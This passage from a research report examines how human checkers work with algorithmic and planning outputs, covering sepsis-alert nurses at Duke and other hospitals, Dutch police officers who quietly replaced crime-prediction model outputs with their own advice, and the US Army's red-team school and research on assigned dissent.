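The same problem has come up with a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, the medical-records company. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports research suggesting that the model may be picking up doctors' suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% with data from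 before anyone ordered a blood culture. Duke's is a different model and may do better on this test. Still, a nurse who sees in the chart that the doctor has just ordered cultures can tell that the alert probably adds nothing new.

The nurses found ways to make the calls more welcome. They grouped patients from the same area of the department into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and asked whether it was a good time. Some began with a detail from the chart to show it was not "a cold call". Hao writes that the nurses decided to make only one call a day, but Sandhu describes only the grouping by area. A single daily call would also fit badly with treatments due within three hours.

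Even the milder tactics can cause delay. Nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to phone, although the model's predictions were already good in the patient's first hour. A doctor busy with a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two. Once the nurse got through, the doctor still had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse and pass the message on.

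Doctors found the calls disruptive, and one described them as "completely disruptive to workflow". But they also said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up, and that a person on the phone got their attention at once. Some became more alert to sepsis in general. One described waiting for the Sepsis Watch people to call and imagining them upstairs, looking down.

The health physicists in Huising's study built relational authority by visiting laboratories and doing useful chores. The Duke nurses also did a useful chore, keeping track of treatments that doctors might have forgotten, but they did it from a distance. One nurse thought the calls would go differently if the nurses were "physically down in the ED". Not all of them would have wanted that, since another nurse preferred watching the screen to turning and cleaning patients on the ward because it was a chance to "use my mind in a different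 way".

### Work that nobody counted

Elish and Watkins call much of this emotional labour, the effort of managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job. Nurses had to sound confident without seeming to give orders, and stay polite to doctors irritated by the interruption. Data & Society calls such work "often hidden and undervalued". Royer (2020), summarising *Repairing Innovation*, adds that the hospital gave the nurses extra responsibilities while promising to save doctors time, and that workers deserve proper pay for this kind of expertise.

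Every week the project team sent hospital staff and managers eight measures, which covered how many patients appeared on the tablet, how long they stayed on the first list, and how many received each treatment on time. None covered how many calls a nurse made, how long the calls took or how often a doctor disagreed. So a manager could have seen treatment improve every week without learning how much work the nurses had put in or whether their calls had helped.

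Something similar may be happening with newer systems. In 2025 Mount Sinai in New York introduced Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients before a heart procedure. The laboratory's director said that it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a nurse testified to the New York City Council that nurses must still check its work, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). The figure is of little use unless it accounts for the time nurses spend checking.

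The evidence on Duke comes largely from people with a stake in the project. Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to design the programme, and several of Sandhu's co-authors were named inventors of the model. The two papers by Sendak and colleagues come from the team that built the model. Elish had independent funding but co-wrote both papers. But these sources report plenty of complaints, which makes them easier to believe.

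### Did fewer patients die?

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* reports that compliance with the three-hour treatment standard during the six-month pilot was double the average of the previous two years. *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, from the health-technology organisation HIMSS, reports that compliance at Duke University Hospital rose from 31% to 68% and that sepsis deaths at Duke's three hospitals fell from 8% to 5.5%.

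The 51% rate that Sendak and colleagues give for the months before the launch can't double. They probably counted three treatments where the official standard counts more. The HIMSS document advertises the organisation's own rating scheme, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It reports that 63% of the old alerts were false, but also that there were more than 5.5 false alerts for every true one, which would make about 85% false.

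Duke registered an evaluation of Sepsis Watch in advance. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. But in 2024 Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues wrote in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nobody had yet reported outcomes such as survival for Sepsis Watch patients.

The evaluation compared patients before and after the launch. Duke had considered assigning patients at random but decided against it because only one hospital was taking part, and a small group of specially trained nurses might have carried their new habits over to the comparison patients. That was sensible, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused an improvement. The model, the phone calls, the training, the weekly reports and a good deal of attention from senior managers all began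 at about the same time.

The death rates can also be misleading because a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will probably find more mild cases. That lowers deaths per diagnosed patient even if no lives are saved.

Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls improved care simply by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. If so, a nurse with a much cruder model might have done nearly as well. There is a hint of this at Ochsner, a Louisiana-based hospital system that paired Epic's much-criticised model with support from remote nurses. Its risk-adjusted death rate for one main group of sepsis patients fell by nearly 20% between 2022 and 2023, according to its own case study for HIMSS (2024). UCHealth in Colorado also uses a remote centre to watch for sepsis, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How UCHealth uses its EHR to reduce sepsis deaths* reports a large fall in deaths there.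 But both hospitals were reporting on themselves and had changed other things as well, so this is weak evidence that the nurses helped, and even weaker evidence that they did so by reminding doctors about sepsis.

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model on records from Summa Health, a community hospital system. Such a study can show whether the model's predictions stay accurate elsewhere, but not whether doctors at another hospital would respond the same way to nurses' calls.

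### Alerts that go straight to the people treating the patient

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, a system that alerts doctors and other clinicians directly. Over two years at five hospitals, it flagged nearly 32,000 cases. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that clinicians evaluated almost 90% of them and confirmed 38% as sepsis. TREWS had caught 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers identified afterwards.

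This is an unusually high response for a software warning. Clinicians had cancelled 86% of the old pop-ups at Duke, and staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Evaluating, cancelling and acknowledging are different actions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. TREWS shows clinicians which factors triggered the alert, and its designers think this is one reason they used it. Duke's nurses had no such list to read out over the phone.

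The Johns Hopkins researchers also looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjusting for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. All the patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so this compares those whose alert was confirmed quickly with those whose alert was not. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster on a quiet shift or when the case is clear, and such patients might do better anyway. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that reports the mortality figures, also notes the lack of random assignment. The result suggests that responding promptly is good for patients, but it doesn't show how many lives TREWS itself saved.

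COMPOSER, at the University of California San Diego, alerts the patient's own nurse. This nurse has seen the patient and can tell the doctor, report that treatment is already under way, or record that no infection is suspected. The system produced about 235 alerts a month in two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse. At Duke, one nurse on duty had about 235 patients to call about in 11 or 12 days. Nurses using COMPOSER said they would notify a doctor at once in about 55% of cases, and dismissed only 5.9% of the alerts without giving an answer.

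The number is low partly because COMPOSER itself can label a patient "indeterminate" if the patient's data look too different from the cases it learned from. Earlier tests had found that this cut false alarms by 75%, which is slightly more than the nurse achieved in the invented example and doesn't require anyone to read a chart.

Boussina and colleagues estimate that the death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than it would have been without COMPOSER (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5 points). Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) puts this at about 60 lives saved a year and quotes an outside researcher who had no major concerns about the method.

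Only 0.8 of the 1.9 points come from an actual fall in the death rate, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points depend on a statistical model's estimate that the rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4%, which may well be right. The study also lasted only five months after the launch and did not examine whether patients without sepsis got antibiotics they didn't need.

Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. They received them about as quickly when nurses said treatment was already in progress. Perhaps notifying a doctor got neglected patients treated as quickly as those already in treatment, or perhaps nurses notified doctors mainly about patients who looked obviously ill.

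Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the more specialised one. Some emergency doctors at Duke had told Sandhu that doctors at a large teaching hospital think about sepsis all the time and that the tool would be more useful elsewhere. The result fits that view, but two hospitals are too few to confirm it.

Better-designed trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to real patients. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with AI alerts got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. That is decent evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. But neither that trial nor the studies at Duke, Johns Hopkins and San Diego compared the same model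 with and without a nurse passing its alerts to doctors, so we can't tell from them how much the nurse adds.

Still, TREWS and COMPOSER got good responses without a remote go-between, so a hospital doesn't always need one.

### A nurse who refused

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. Following the protocol, the charge nurse (the nurse running the shift) told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. When he said so, the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused.

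A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. This is the account Hart gave Scientific American. The hospital would not comment on the case.

Hart did the work of an embedded checker without being assigned to it. He noticed the problem because he was standing next to the patient, which the Duke nurses never were. His objection failed at first, and it changed the treatment only because someone with more authority happened to overhear it. If the doctor had been in the next room, Hart might have faced a disciplinary hearing, or another nurse might have given the fluids.

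An assigned checker might not have done better. A Sepsis Watch nurse could have found the kidney disease in the chart, but the nurse's call would have been about whether the patient had sepsis, not how much fluid to give. The alert may also have been correct, since a patient can have both sepsis and failing kidneys. The mistake was in the protocol, which treated the alert as an order to give fluids. A hospital could fix that by requiring staff to check for kidney failure first.

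Nor does putting a team between the software and the ward always reduce the burden. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. (Kaiser said that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.)

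### Can the person promoting a tool also doubt it?

Duke relied heavily on champions, respected insiders who promote a new tool among their colleagues. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the groups involved. Doctors and nurses who had helped design Sepsis Watch presented it as a home-grown answer to a local problem, while the statisticians and developers stayed in the background. Nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations. The first nurse to use the system on duty had helped design it.

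The idea that such people matter is old in hospital computing. In 2003 Ash, Stavri and colleagues studied systems in which doctors enter orders on a computer, in *Implementing computerized physician order entry*. They credited success to "special people", including supportive managers, clinical champions, and staff who moved between the technical team and the users. Studying successes makes this hard to establish, because failed projects may have had champions too.

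Later reviews have not fully solved this problem. In 2016, Shea and Belden reviewed research on champions of health information technology and found little that measured the champions' impact. Miech and colleagues reviewed about 200 articles on champions in health care for *Inside help* (2018). Individual studies consistently described champions as a good influence, but most recorded only whether there was one, and very few assigned champions at random. Random assignment matters because a hospital where a respected doctor volunteers to promote a tool may also have a better tool or more cooperative staff.

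*The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos et al., 2022) reviewed 35 studies and found some evidence that organisations with champions used new practices more. The evidence that champions changed what individual clinicians did, or improved patients' health, was mixed or limited. The review could not establish that champions caused the greater use, so it is reasonable to appoint a champion but not to assume that one will make a difference.

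All of these reviews treat more use as success, but a checker also has to stop people from using a tool's output when it is wrong. A champion who has spent months persuading colleagues to trust the tool may be slow to see an error or reluctant to mention it. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse had the idea for an AI tool that predicts bedsores and now trains other nurses to use it. A manager there says her enthusiasm is part of the reason so many use it. That may be excellent for patients, but high use doesn't show whether the predictions are right.

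Duke shows signs of this tension. The nurses there rated the model's accuracy more highly than the doctors did. Three of the eight nurses whom Sandhu interviewed had helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven doctors, and the project team had been sending the nurses data on its success. But the nurses had also used the model far more and were comparing it with an older warning score that they considered much worse, so they may simply have been better informed.

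They also acted more sceptically than their praise suggested. They read the charts without being told to and delayed some calls until they had more information. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time. Criticism from a tool's champion can also be harder for colleagues to dismiss as fear of technology. By contrast, when Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, joined other nurses in questioning a wearable sensor before its introduction, she felt that people saw them as resistant to technology. After about a year the hospital decided not to adopt the sensor, because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

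Ash and colleagues' list of special people also includes the "curmudgeon", a vocal sceptic whose objections can be useful to the people running the project. This suggests that a hospital doesn't need one person to be both enthusiastic and sceptical. Duke gave some of the doubting to an outside board, which monitored safety, and to the clinical team, which set targets in advance and talked frankly about switching the system off if it missed them. But neither arrangement helps with a wrong alert at night, when the only person reading the chart may be a nurse who helped to design the system. A hospital could test whether this matters by mixing known false alerts into a training exercise and comparing how many the champions and the other nurses let through.

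## Intelligence officers who interpret crime predictions for Dutch police

Intelligence officers in the Dutch police were back-office staff whose job was roughly to check a machine-learning system's crime predictions for the managers who planned patrols. Such predictions are harder to check than a sepsis alert, because a nurse can read the patient's chart but a predicted burglary has not happened yet. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how the officers gradually stopped passing on the system's predictions and offered their own advice instead, without the managers noticing.

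The case involves a fairly simple kind of AI. The officers were supposed to explain its predictions and adjust them to local circumstances, which made them partly embedded checkers and partly knowledge brokers, people who translate what one group knows into terms another group can use. Waardenburg did the fieldwork over 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, in an intelligence department of about 15 people in a large Dutch city. It included 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews.

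### A map without reasons

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) estimated where and when common crimes such as burglary were most likely. It divided the country into 125-metre squares. For each square, the developers assembled three years of data at two-week intervals. The data included 28 variables about crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 about the population, such as average age and house prices. CAS used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight and combines the weighted variables into a probability. It set the weights by comparing the data for each date with the crimes of the following two weeks.

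Police data scientists began developing CAS in 2012. They built it in-house so that sensitive data would stay with the police, and left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. CAS produced a map on which riskier squares had darker colours, and users could select the type of crime and the time of day. By the end of 2017, more than 90 police stations were using it.

The map did not show why a square was risky or what to do about it. The lead developer doubted that police officers would work this out for themselves, describing them as "very eager to act and not very eager to think". One manager could not follow what an intelligence officer was saying and replied, "You lost me at http."

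*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes how the police filled the gap with "information officers", who already searched police databases on request and had low status. One of them called the job a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses". In 2013 the police renamed them intelligence officers and asked them to interpret the predictions as well, by updating them after local events such as an arrest, adding context and looking for causes. The developers assumed the officers could do this without knowing how the model worked, and one said "they just get the maps".

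### From messenger to curator

At first the officers just passed the predictions on to managers, which Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva call the messenger stage. To produce a weekly overview, an officer had to select a time block from a menu 168 times (42 blocks for each of four types of crime) and type every prediction into a Word document, which could take a day or two. An officer called Eva (all the names are pseudonyms) assumed that the managers "probably know what's behind the predictions". The managers didn't know, and they made little use of the lists, which one of them found too broad to act on.

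In the second stage, the officers became interpreters and tried to explain the predictions. They asked the developers for a tool that would show the reasons for each one, and one officer said that even the top three would help, but the developers gave them a list of all the variables. An officer called Fred explained that this wasn't enough because the police needed to know why a particular square was red. They could patrol it if the reason was past burglaries, but if the reason was that the residents were rich, it might be better to warn them to improve their locks.

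The officers then searched police reports for explanations. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning, and the officers thought this was because it used only the start of the period given in a burglary report, such as 8:00 when residents had been out from 8:00 to 18:00. They suggested another method, but the developers replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, the lead developer answered that the location was in fact a parking area.

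The intelligence officers made more progress with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with police officers and asked what was going on in the predicted locations. Managers told them to keep their advice short and to name suspects where they could. So they cut the weekly list from about 28 time blocks to 5 and from about 56 locations to 2, and added details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. Managers started to follow the advice and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

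Finally, the officers became curators, who chose or replaced the predictions. The head of their department encouraged this, saying that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". The local IT desk built them an Excel-based tool for coding and analysing old police reports. The tool could not make predictions, but the officers could see how it reached its figures. They now identified a problem themselves and sometimes checked afterwards whether the CAS predictions matched. An officer called Wendy said, "We don't refer to CAS anymore." A typical recommendation, to test drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, fitted on a single slide that gave no source.

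The managers did not know this. The department head wanted to keep the choice of tools away from them, because they "just need a clear recommendation". The managers looked at their phones while the officers explained the slides, then usually followed the slides' recommendations and still gave CAS the credit.

### Why the officers' judgement took over

The officers learned what managers wanted because managers told them, and paid more attention to advice that met those wants. They had no similar way to learn about the prediction model, CAS. Its developers worked in another building, met the officers about twice a year and did not explain individual predictions. So the officers got better at writing advice that people would use, but relied on their own judgement when they couldn't explain a prediction. A manager who saw only the finished slide could not tell whether the advice came from CAS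 or from the officer.

Like Huising's health physicists, the officers gained relational authority by spending time with the people they advised. But a health physicist can use a Geiger counter to check immediately whether a bench is contaminated, while the officers mostly learned whether managers liked their advice rather than whether it was correct.

Patrol officers deferred to intelligence officers as well. In June 2018 an intelligence officer called Louisa found a suspect in the police databases who might be linked to a prediction of public nuisance, and added him to a briefing slide. Some police officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by replying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". Another police officer thought neighbourhood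 officers were too subjective and preferred to go by what "the data shows", though he may have been choosing an intelligence officer's opinion over a neighbourhood officer's.

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva probably overstate the boundary between the officers and the model when they describe it as impassable. In a logistic regression, each variable contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so the developers could have listed the largest contributions for every red square. Such a list can mislead when variables overlap, and it doesn't show what causes burglaries. The system may also have been more complicated than a logistic regression. *Predictive policing* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), an evaluation for the Dutch police academy, describes it as also using neural networks, which are harder to interpret.

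But the answer to Fred's question may simply have been that squares mostly turned red because burglars had been there before. Mali and colleagues report that in the national pilot of CAS, crime history largely determined the predictions and the other variables hardly mattered. If the developers had told the officers this, the officers might have spent much less time looking for explanations.

This is some evidence of substitution. The police relied on the officers' interpretations instead of the repair the officers had asked for, which looks feasible. However, there is no sign that anyone compared the costs, and the police had created the officers' role before the officers asked for the tool. The officers' success may also have reduced the pressure on the developers, who believed the officers were making the predictions meaningful.

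### Were the officers right?

The officers were probably right on some points. If a family is out from 8:00 to 18:00, a burglar could have come at any time in those ten hours. Counting the burglary at 8:00 makes mornings look more dangerous than they are and afternoons safer. The officers' own tool accounted for the whole period, which seems more sensible.

Local knowledge can also be more up to date than the data. The team running the national pilot gave Mali and colleagues the example of a closed exit on the A10, Amsterdam's ring road. A person can guess that burglaries will become less likely in the neighbourhood by that exit and more likely in the next neighbourhood along. CAS could not adjust until it had data on enough new burglaries. An officer may also know that the police have just arrested a prolific burglar.

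Other changes are harder to defend. The officers deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. CAS already took recent burglaries into account, so the officers were counting the same evidence twice. They were also deleting the predictions from which the police were most likely to learn something new.

In November 2017 Louisa had to choose between two hotspots that came up regularly and two that otherwise never appeared. She and a colleague picked the unfamiliar ones because they thought the police would get bored with the same places. This may have been reasonable, but it depends on how likely a burglary is at each hotspot and how often patrols act on each warning, and Louisa didn't have those figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar hotspot has a 6% chance of a burglary and a new one has a 4% chance. If patrols act on half of the familiar warnings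 and 80% of the new ones, they will be in the right place 3% of the time with the familiar hotspot and 3.2% with the new one. If they act on only 70% of the new warnings, the familiar hotspot is the better choice.

Mali and colleagues thought it very doubtful that human estimates deserved more trust than CAS. In the pilot, information staff mainly looked for confirmation of the predictions in records of past burglaries, although CAS had used much the same history. One staff member in Groningen was disappointed that the CAS maps were so unsurprising, but would not give up the older hotspot maps until the two agreed well enough. A new system can't easily match the old maps and also show staff something new.

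Wendy said that managers "actually always" followed the officers' recommendations at meetings, so the share they followed was probably close to 100%. The officers had gained influence that many checkers lack. But nobody could say how often they caught the model's errors or whether their advice was better than the model's, and the managers would have accepted a bad correction as readily as a good one.

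### Did CAS reduce crime?

Mali and colleagues examined 98 two-week forecasts for Amsterdam, from the end of 2011 to September 2015. On average, the 3% of squares rated riskiest contained 13.5% of the burglaries, 4.5 times what chance would produce. But a simple map of past burglaries would probably have beaten chance too, because the same squares tended to recur in the top 3%, and 85% of squares never appeared there in nearly four years.

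The national pilot tested CAS in four police teams from October 2015 to the end of January 2016. The evaluation compared monthly burglaries from September to February with the same months a year earlier. Burglaries fell by an average of 8.9% in Enschede, 7.8% in Groningen-Noord and 5.2% in Hoorn, and rose by 8.6% in Hoefkade (The Hague). Nationally, they fell by 13.9%. Mali and colleagues found no sign that CAS had reduced burglary.

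This doesn't show that the predictions were useless, because the teams often did little with them. In Hoorn, instructions based on CAS frequently didn't reach the patrols. Hoefkade could spare at most two people to act on the predictions, and often none. The comparison also included several weeks when the pilot was not running.

The station that Waardenburg studied had a much better result. Burglaries there fell by 47% in a year, and it won a national award for the largest reduction. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. But the station with the largest fall tends to have been lucky as well, and Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva suggest that burglars may have been moving into cybercrime. Even if the new way of working helped, the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to CAS and how much to the officers who edited its predictions.

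The police have since dropped CAS. *The Practice of Predictive Identification* (Jansen, 2024) reports that police elsewhere in Europe had already halted many systems that predict the location of crime. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether it was true that CAS had never had measurable criteria for success. The justice minister replied in March that the results of prevention are generally difficult to measure, and that CAS had helped several teams but its exact operational value was unclear (van Weel, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*). The police had reviewed the system against current standards and concluded that fixing its shortcomings was not worth the effort.

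Van Weel also told parliament that CAS assessed areas and never people. That is true of the model, but Louisa had added a man to the slide, so the model's restriction to areas gave him little protection.

### What the police could have recorded

To find out whether the officers were improving the predictions, the police would have needed to save each week's full CAS list, the officers' version and the reason for every change. They could then have compared both lists with the crimes that followed. They would also have needed to record where patrols went. They did not do this systematically, and Mali and colleagues recommended that they should. If a patrol scares off a burglar and nobody records the patrol, the prediction looks wrong, and CAS may rate the place as safer next time.

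A log is a better guide than personal experience to whether officers delete the right predictions. Amsterdam had about 266 burglaries in an average two-week period, and about 36 of them fell in the 298 squares that CAS rated as riskiest. At least 88% of those squares therefore had no burglary, so an officer who deleted predictions at random would seem right nearly nine times out of ten.

A fairer test would compare the officers' two chosen locations each week with the two that CAS rated highest. Over 50 weeks, one station would produce 100 locations from the officers and 100 from the model. If burglars struck at 12 of the officers' locations and 10 of the model's, the difference could easily be luck. Across 90 stations, the same rates would give 1,080 and 900 out of 9,000 each, which would be strong evidence that the officers were improving on the model's choices.

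Patrols complicate this comparison. If police patrol the locations on the intelligence officers' list and prevent burglaries there, the intelligence officers will look worse than they are. Stations could avoid this problem by tossing a coin each week to decide which list the patrols follow, then comparing total burglaries in the two sets of weeks.

The reasons in the log would matter too, because officers might be good at allowing for road closures but bad at deciding which predictions to delete. The reasons could also have helped the developers fix the model. If officers at dozens of stations had logged the same complaint about morning burglaries, the developers could have tested both ways of estimating the time of a burglary against cases where a camera or an alarm had recorded the exact time.

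## Red teams on military staffs

The Dutch intelligence officers came to overrule a model gradually and without planning to, whereas the US Army deliberately trained officers to challenge the plans of their own headquarters, at a school it ran from 2004. People wrote those plans, so the case is mostly about whether a team heeds someone assigned to object, and AI comes into it only recently. Psychologists have studied the same problem in experiments, and some results suggest that assigning someone to object can weaken the objection.

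### The Army's school for sceptics

In this report, a red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan's assumptions. The armed forces also use the term for hackers who test the military's own networks, staff who play the enemy in wargames, and people who check targeting for possible harm to civilians. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, explains that a wargame can't replace a group that challenges assumptions, because a plan can do well against the enemy's moves in a wargame and still rest on a wrong assumption about allied forces, supplies or politics.

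After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders looked back at what their planners had got wrong. The planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and underestimated sectarian violence. They had also failed to see that purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party could feed an insurgency. In 2004 the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach planners to recognise such mistakes earlier. (The U.S. Army (2014) has also given the founding year as 2006, which is when the first class of red team leaders graduated, according to Richmeier (2006), in *Army pilot program graduates students*.)

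The full course lasted 18 weeks and was mainly for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. UFMCS taught them non-Western theory, world religions and methods of critical thinking. They also worked through case studies, talked to deployed commands and spent a week on a practical exercise. Much of the teaching was about cultural empathy, self-awareness and ways to reduce groupthink, the pull towards agreement that stops a group from weighing alternatives.

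Graduates usually joined a commander's staff at a higher headquarters, according to the Army's planning manual as cited in *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026). They therefore worked for the commander whose plans they questioned. Oren adds that most red teams now sit in intelligence sections, whose members typically have no red-team training. Intelligence staff study the enemy, so this placement may lead a red team to focus on the enemy's thinking rather than its own side's assumptions.

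Official doctrine on red teams came after staffs had already begun using them. Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 and later Joint Publication 5-0, which guide planning across the armed services, encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review but did not require planners to do anything with the results.

### Two warnings at Central Command

Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. Afghan forces collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

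The planners acknowledged that the red team might be right, but struggled to act on its objections. They had no clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an explicit order, and no incentive to complicate work that was already difficult. No one was required to show decision-makers the alternatives either. So although the red team detected two serious errors, neither objection seems to have changed the plans much.

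This is one former member's account, and it doesn't cover the team's other objections, some of which may have been wrong. People tend to remember the warnings that came true. Still, the obstacles Gerber describes would have blocked good and bad objections alike.

Gerber's remedy borrows from a 2015 directive that requires US intelligence agencies to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected the alternatives. Commanders would have to hear the red team's findings, and planners would have to write down their reasons for rejecting any of them. Planners would still be free to disagree, but someone could later use the record to work out how often the red team had been right and how often the planners had listened.

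### Why the school closed

The Army stopped funding the school on 1 October 2021. A year earlier, its director, Mark French, had announced that the Army would "repurpose our $2.5 million for other priorities" (quoted in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University*, 2020). French said that the armed forces would no longer be able to train red teamers. This was a slight overstatement, since some instruction survives in special operations, cyber units, service schools and online modules.

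Some military experts quoted by Coffee or Die, a military news site, called the decision shortsighted and linked it to preparations for high-tech war with Russia or China. A school that taught cultural empathy would have looked more useful during the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. Gerber also blames tight deadlines, limited resources and people's dislike of being challenged. These explanations are plausible, but the only documented reason is that the Army wanted to spend the money on something else.

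The sum was tiny by military standards, which suggests that the school had few powerful defenders. It may also have had little evidence of results to show them. Neither Oren nor Gerber cites a count of plans that red teams changed or improved.

A command may keep the name of red teaming without the practice. Many kept "red cells" that imitate the enemy but gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning. Gerber also quotes a 2024 Data & Society study, which found that organisations often "enroll red teaming for optics". In those cases the role would be symbolic.

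### What Oren counted and what he wants

Oren, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, argues that the Army has far too few trained red teamers, especially in its smaller formations. In September 2024 he searched the Army's personnel structure and found 235 posts marked for red teamers across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. He also found that the Army's planning manual, which has more than 400 pages, mentions red teaming 10 times, while the Marine Corps' manual mentions it 61 times.

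The number of posts is the better evidence, but some of the posts may be empty or held by someone without the training. The count may also be too low, because Oren searched for the skill code 7J, while an old UFMCS course page gives 7G as the code for graduates of the 18-week course. If the Army still used both codes in 2024, he missed some posts. He also doesn't break the 235 posts down by level, so the claim that smaller formations lack red teamers depends mostly on the manual's remark that red teamers usually serve at higher headquarters.

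He recommends much more than this evidence supports. He wants the Army to reopen a formal school and put trained red teamers in every division (about 20,000 soldiers), brigade (about 5,000) and battalion (about 600) to take part in all stages of planning. He argues that this would lead to better plans, but he doesn't compare units with red teams to units without them.

Oren instead offers historical examples. A retired general told him that expert red-team analysis had helped the 7th Infantry Division in the US invasion of Panama, and Oren describes the deception that misled Germany before the Normandy landings of 1944 as another success. Both came long before the Army opened its school, so if they count as red teaming, they suggest that good planners can do it without an 18-week course.

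Oren's plan would make red teaming an extra duty, which keeps the cost down but makes the red teamer part planner and part checker. In a battalion, that person might also have to criticise the plan of the officer who writes their appraisal. Gerber's proposal is more modest and fits the evidence better. Under it, only headquarters that constantly plan for complicated, high-stakes wars would keep a permanent team. Others would bring in reviewers for major exercises or rely on planners with some training, and the Defense Department would study which arrangement works where.

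### Does it matter that the objection was assigned?

Business researchers have tested assigned dissent since the 1970s, mainly by comparing devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises the group's plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a rival plan. In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking. The groups with assigned dissent produced better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

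*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same trade-off in a follow-up with middle managers. Assigned conflict led to better decisions and made people reconsider their assumptions more, but it also made them less accepting of the result. Practice improved the decisions and shortened the meetings. Low acceptance could be a serious drawback on a military staff, whose members have to carry out the plan.

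Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, suggest why conflict helps. Groups that used it made better recommendations than their average member had, but consensus groups did not. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments also found devil's advocacy more effective than relying only on an expert's recommendation.

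None of this shows that an assigned critic is as good as a colleague who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared the two, and Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two of the experiments. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much money to award an injured person. Everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant saw arguments attributed to the other three but written in advance by the experimenters.

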